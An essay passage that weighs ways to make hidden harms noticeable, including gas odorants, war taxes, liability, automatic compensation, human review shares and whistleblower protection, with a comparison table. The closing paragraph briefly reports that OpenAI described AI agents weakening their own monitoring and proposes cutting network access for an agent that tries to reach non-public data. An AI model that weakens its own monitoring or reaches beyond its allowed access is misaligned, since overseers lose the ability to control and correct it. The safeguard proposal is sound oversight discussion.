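Any plan to bring back a burden that people used to notice has to answer the objection already raised about soldiers and content moderators, that nobody should face danger or trauma just to give other people information. This principle can't be absolute, because test pilots and volunteers in early drug trials accept danger largely to produce information, and few people think this is always wrong. But they consent, they know the purpose, others try to reduce the risk, and no safer method would answer the question. Sending soldiers in place of an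 equally good drone would fail at least the last condition, because a government can count deaths and Congress can demand a vote without putting soldiers at risk. Moderators' daily exposure to abuse also fails it, since auditors could check a sample of decisions with far less exposure.

The objection clearly doesn't apply to odorants and artificial feel. The smell is unpleasant but harmless at the strength used, and it protects the person who smells it. The objection also doesn't apply to liability and compensation, because they move a loss away from the victim. A war tax causes no trauma, but it takes money from people who opposed the war, and a flat tax would hurt poor households most.

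Having people handle a share of the cases is acceptable when the cases are ordinary. For violent videos, a company would need to limit each moderator's exposure, blur images, and let moderators refuse without losing pay. If moderators still suffered serious distress, the company should stop assigning them the videos and accept a weaker signal of harm. Whistleblower protection doesn't require anyone to enter danger, but a witness may still risk her career, and a company or regulator that relies on her should have to bear more of that risk.

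The objection also applies to smaller burdens. A hospital shouldn't make doctors type notes for two hours just so they stay angry about paperwork when it could count the required items instead.

### Choosing between them

Nobody has tested these options side by side, so the ratings here are judgments.

| Option | Speed | Independence from the operator | Hard to ignore | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
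| Odorant or artificial feel | Seconds to minutes | Moderate, since the operator maintains it | Very, for the person it reaches | Low per user |
| Forced stop | Hours to weeks | Low | Fairly, until people click through | Delay |
| War tax | Months to years | Low, since the government sets it | Fairly, unless employers withhold it | High for taxpayers, but it replaces borrowing |
| Liability | Years | High | Very, if awards are large | Legal fees and damages |
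| Insurance premium | Usually yearly | Fairly high | Moderately | Premiums and inspections |
| Automatic compensation | Weeks to months | Low unless outsiders find the errors | Depends on the amount | Grows with the harm |
| 1% human share | A day for common faults, decades for rare ones | Low | Moderately | About 30 staff in the example |
| Protected staff reports | Unpredictable | High if staff can go outside | Moderately, more if public | Low |

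The fastest warnings exist where engineers already knew the danger and could attach a sensation to it, such as the smell added to natural gas. Nobody can design such a warning for an unknown fault in a benefits system. An outside audit linked to automatic compensation looks like the best starting point there, because the agency would pay for errors even if no applicant complained. Having people handle a small share of cases could also reveal problems that the records leave out.

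An audit or a 1 percent share would almost certainly miss a rare disaster, and compensation comes after the damage, so rare disasters need a different safeguard. For example, an AI agent that tries to reach non-public data could lose its network access until a person reviews the attempt. The operator would still control this safeguard, and in October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had weakened their own monitoring. People who see the safeguard fail therefore need a protected way to tell someone outside the operator's organization.
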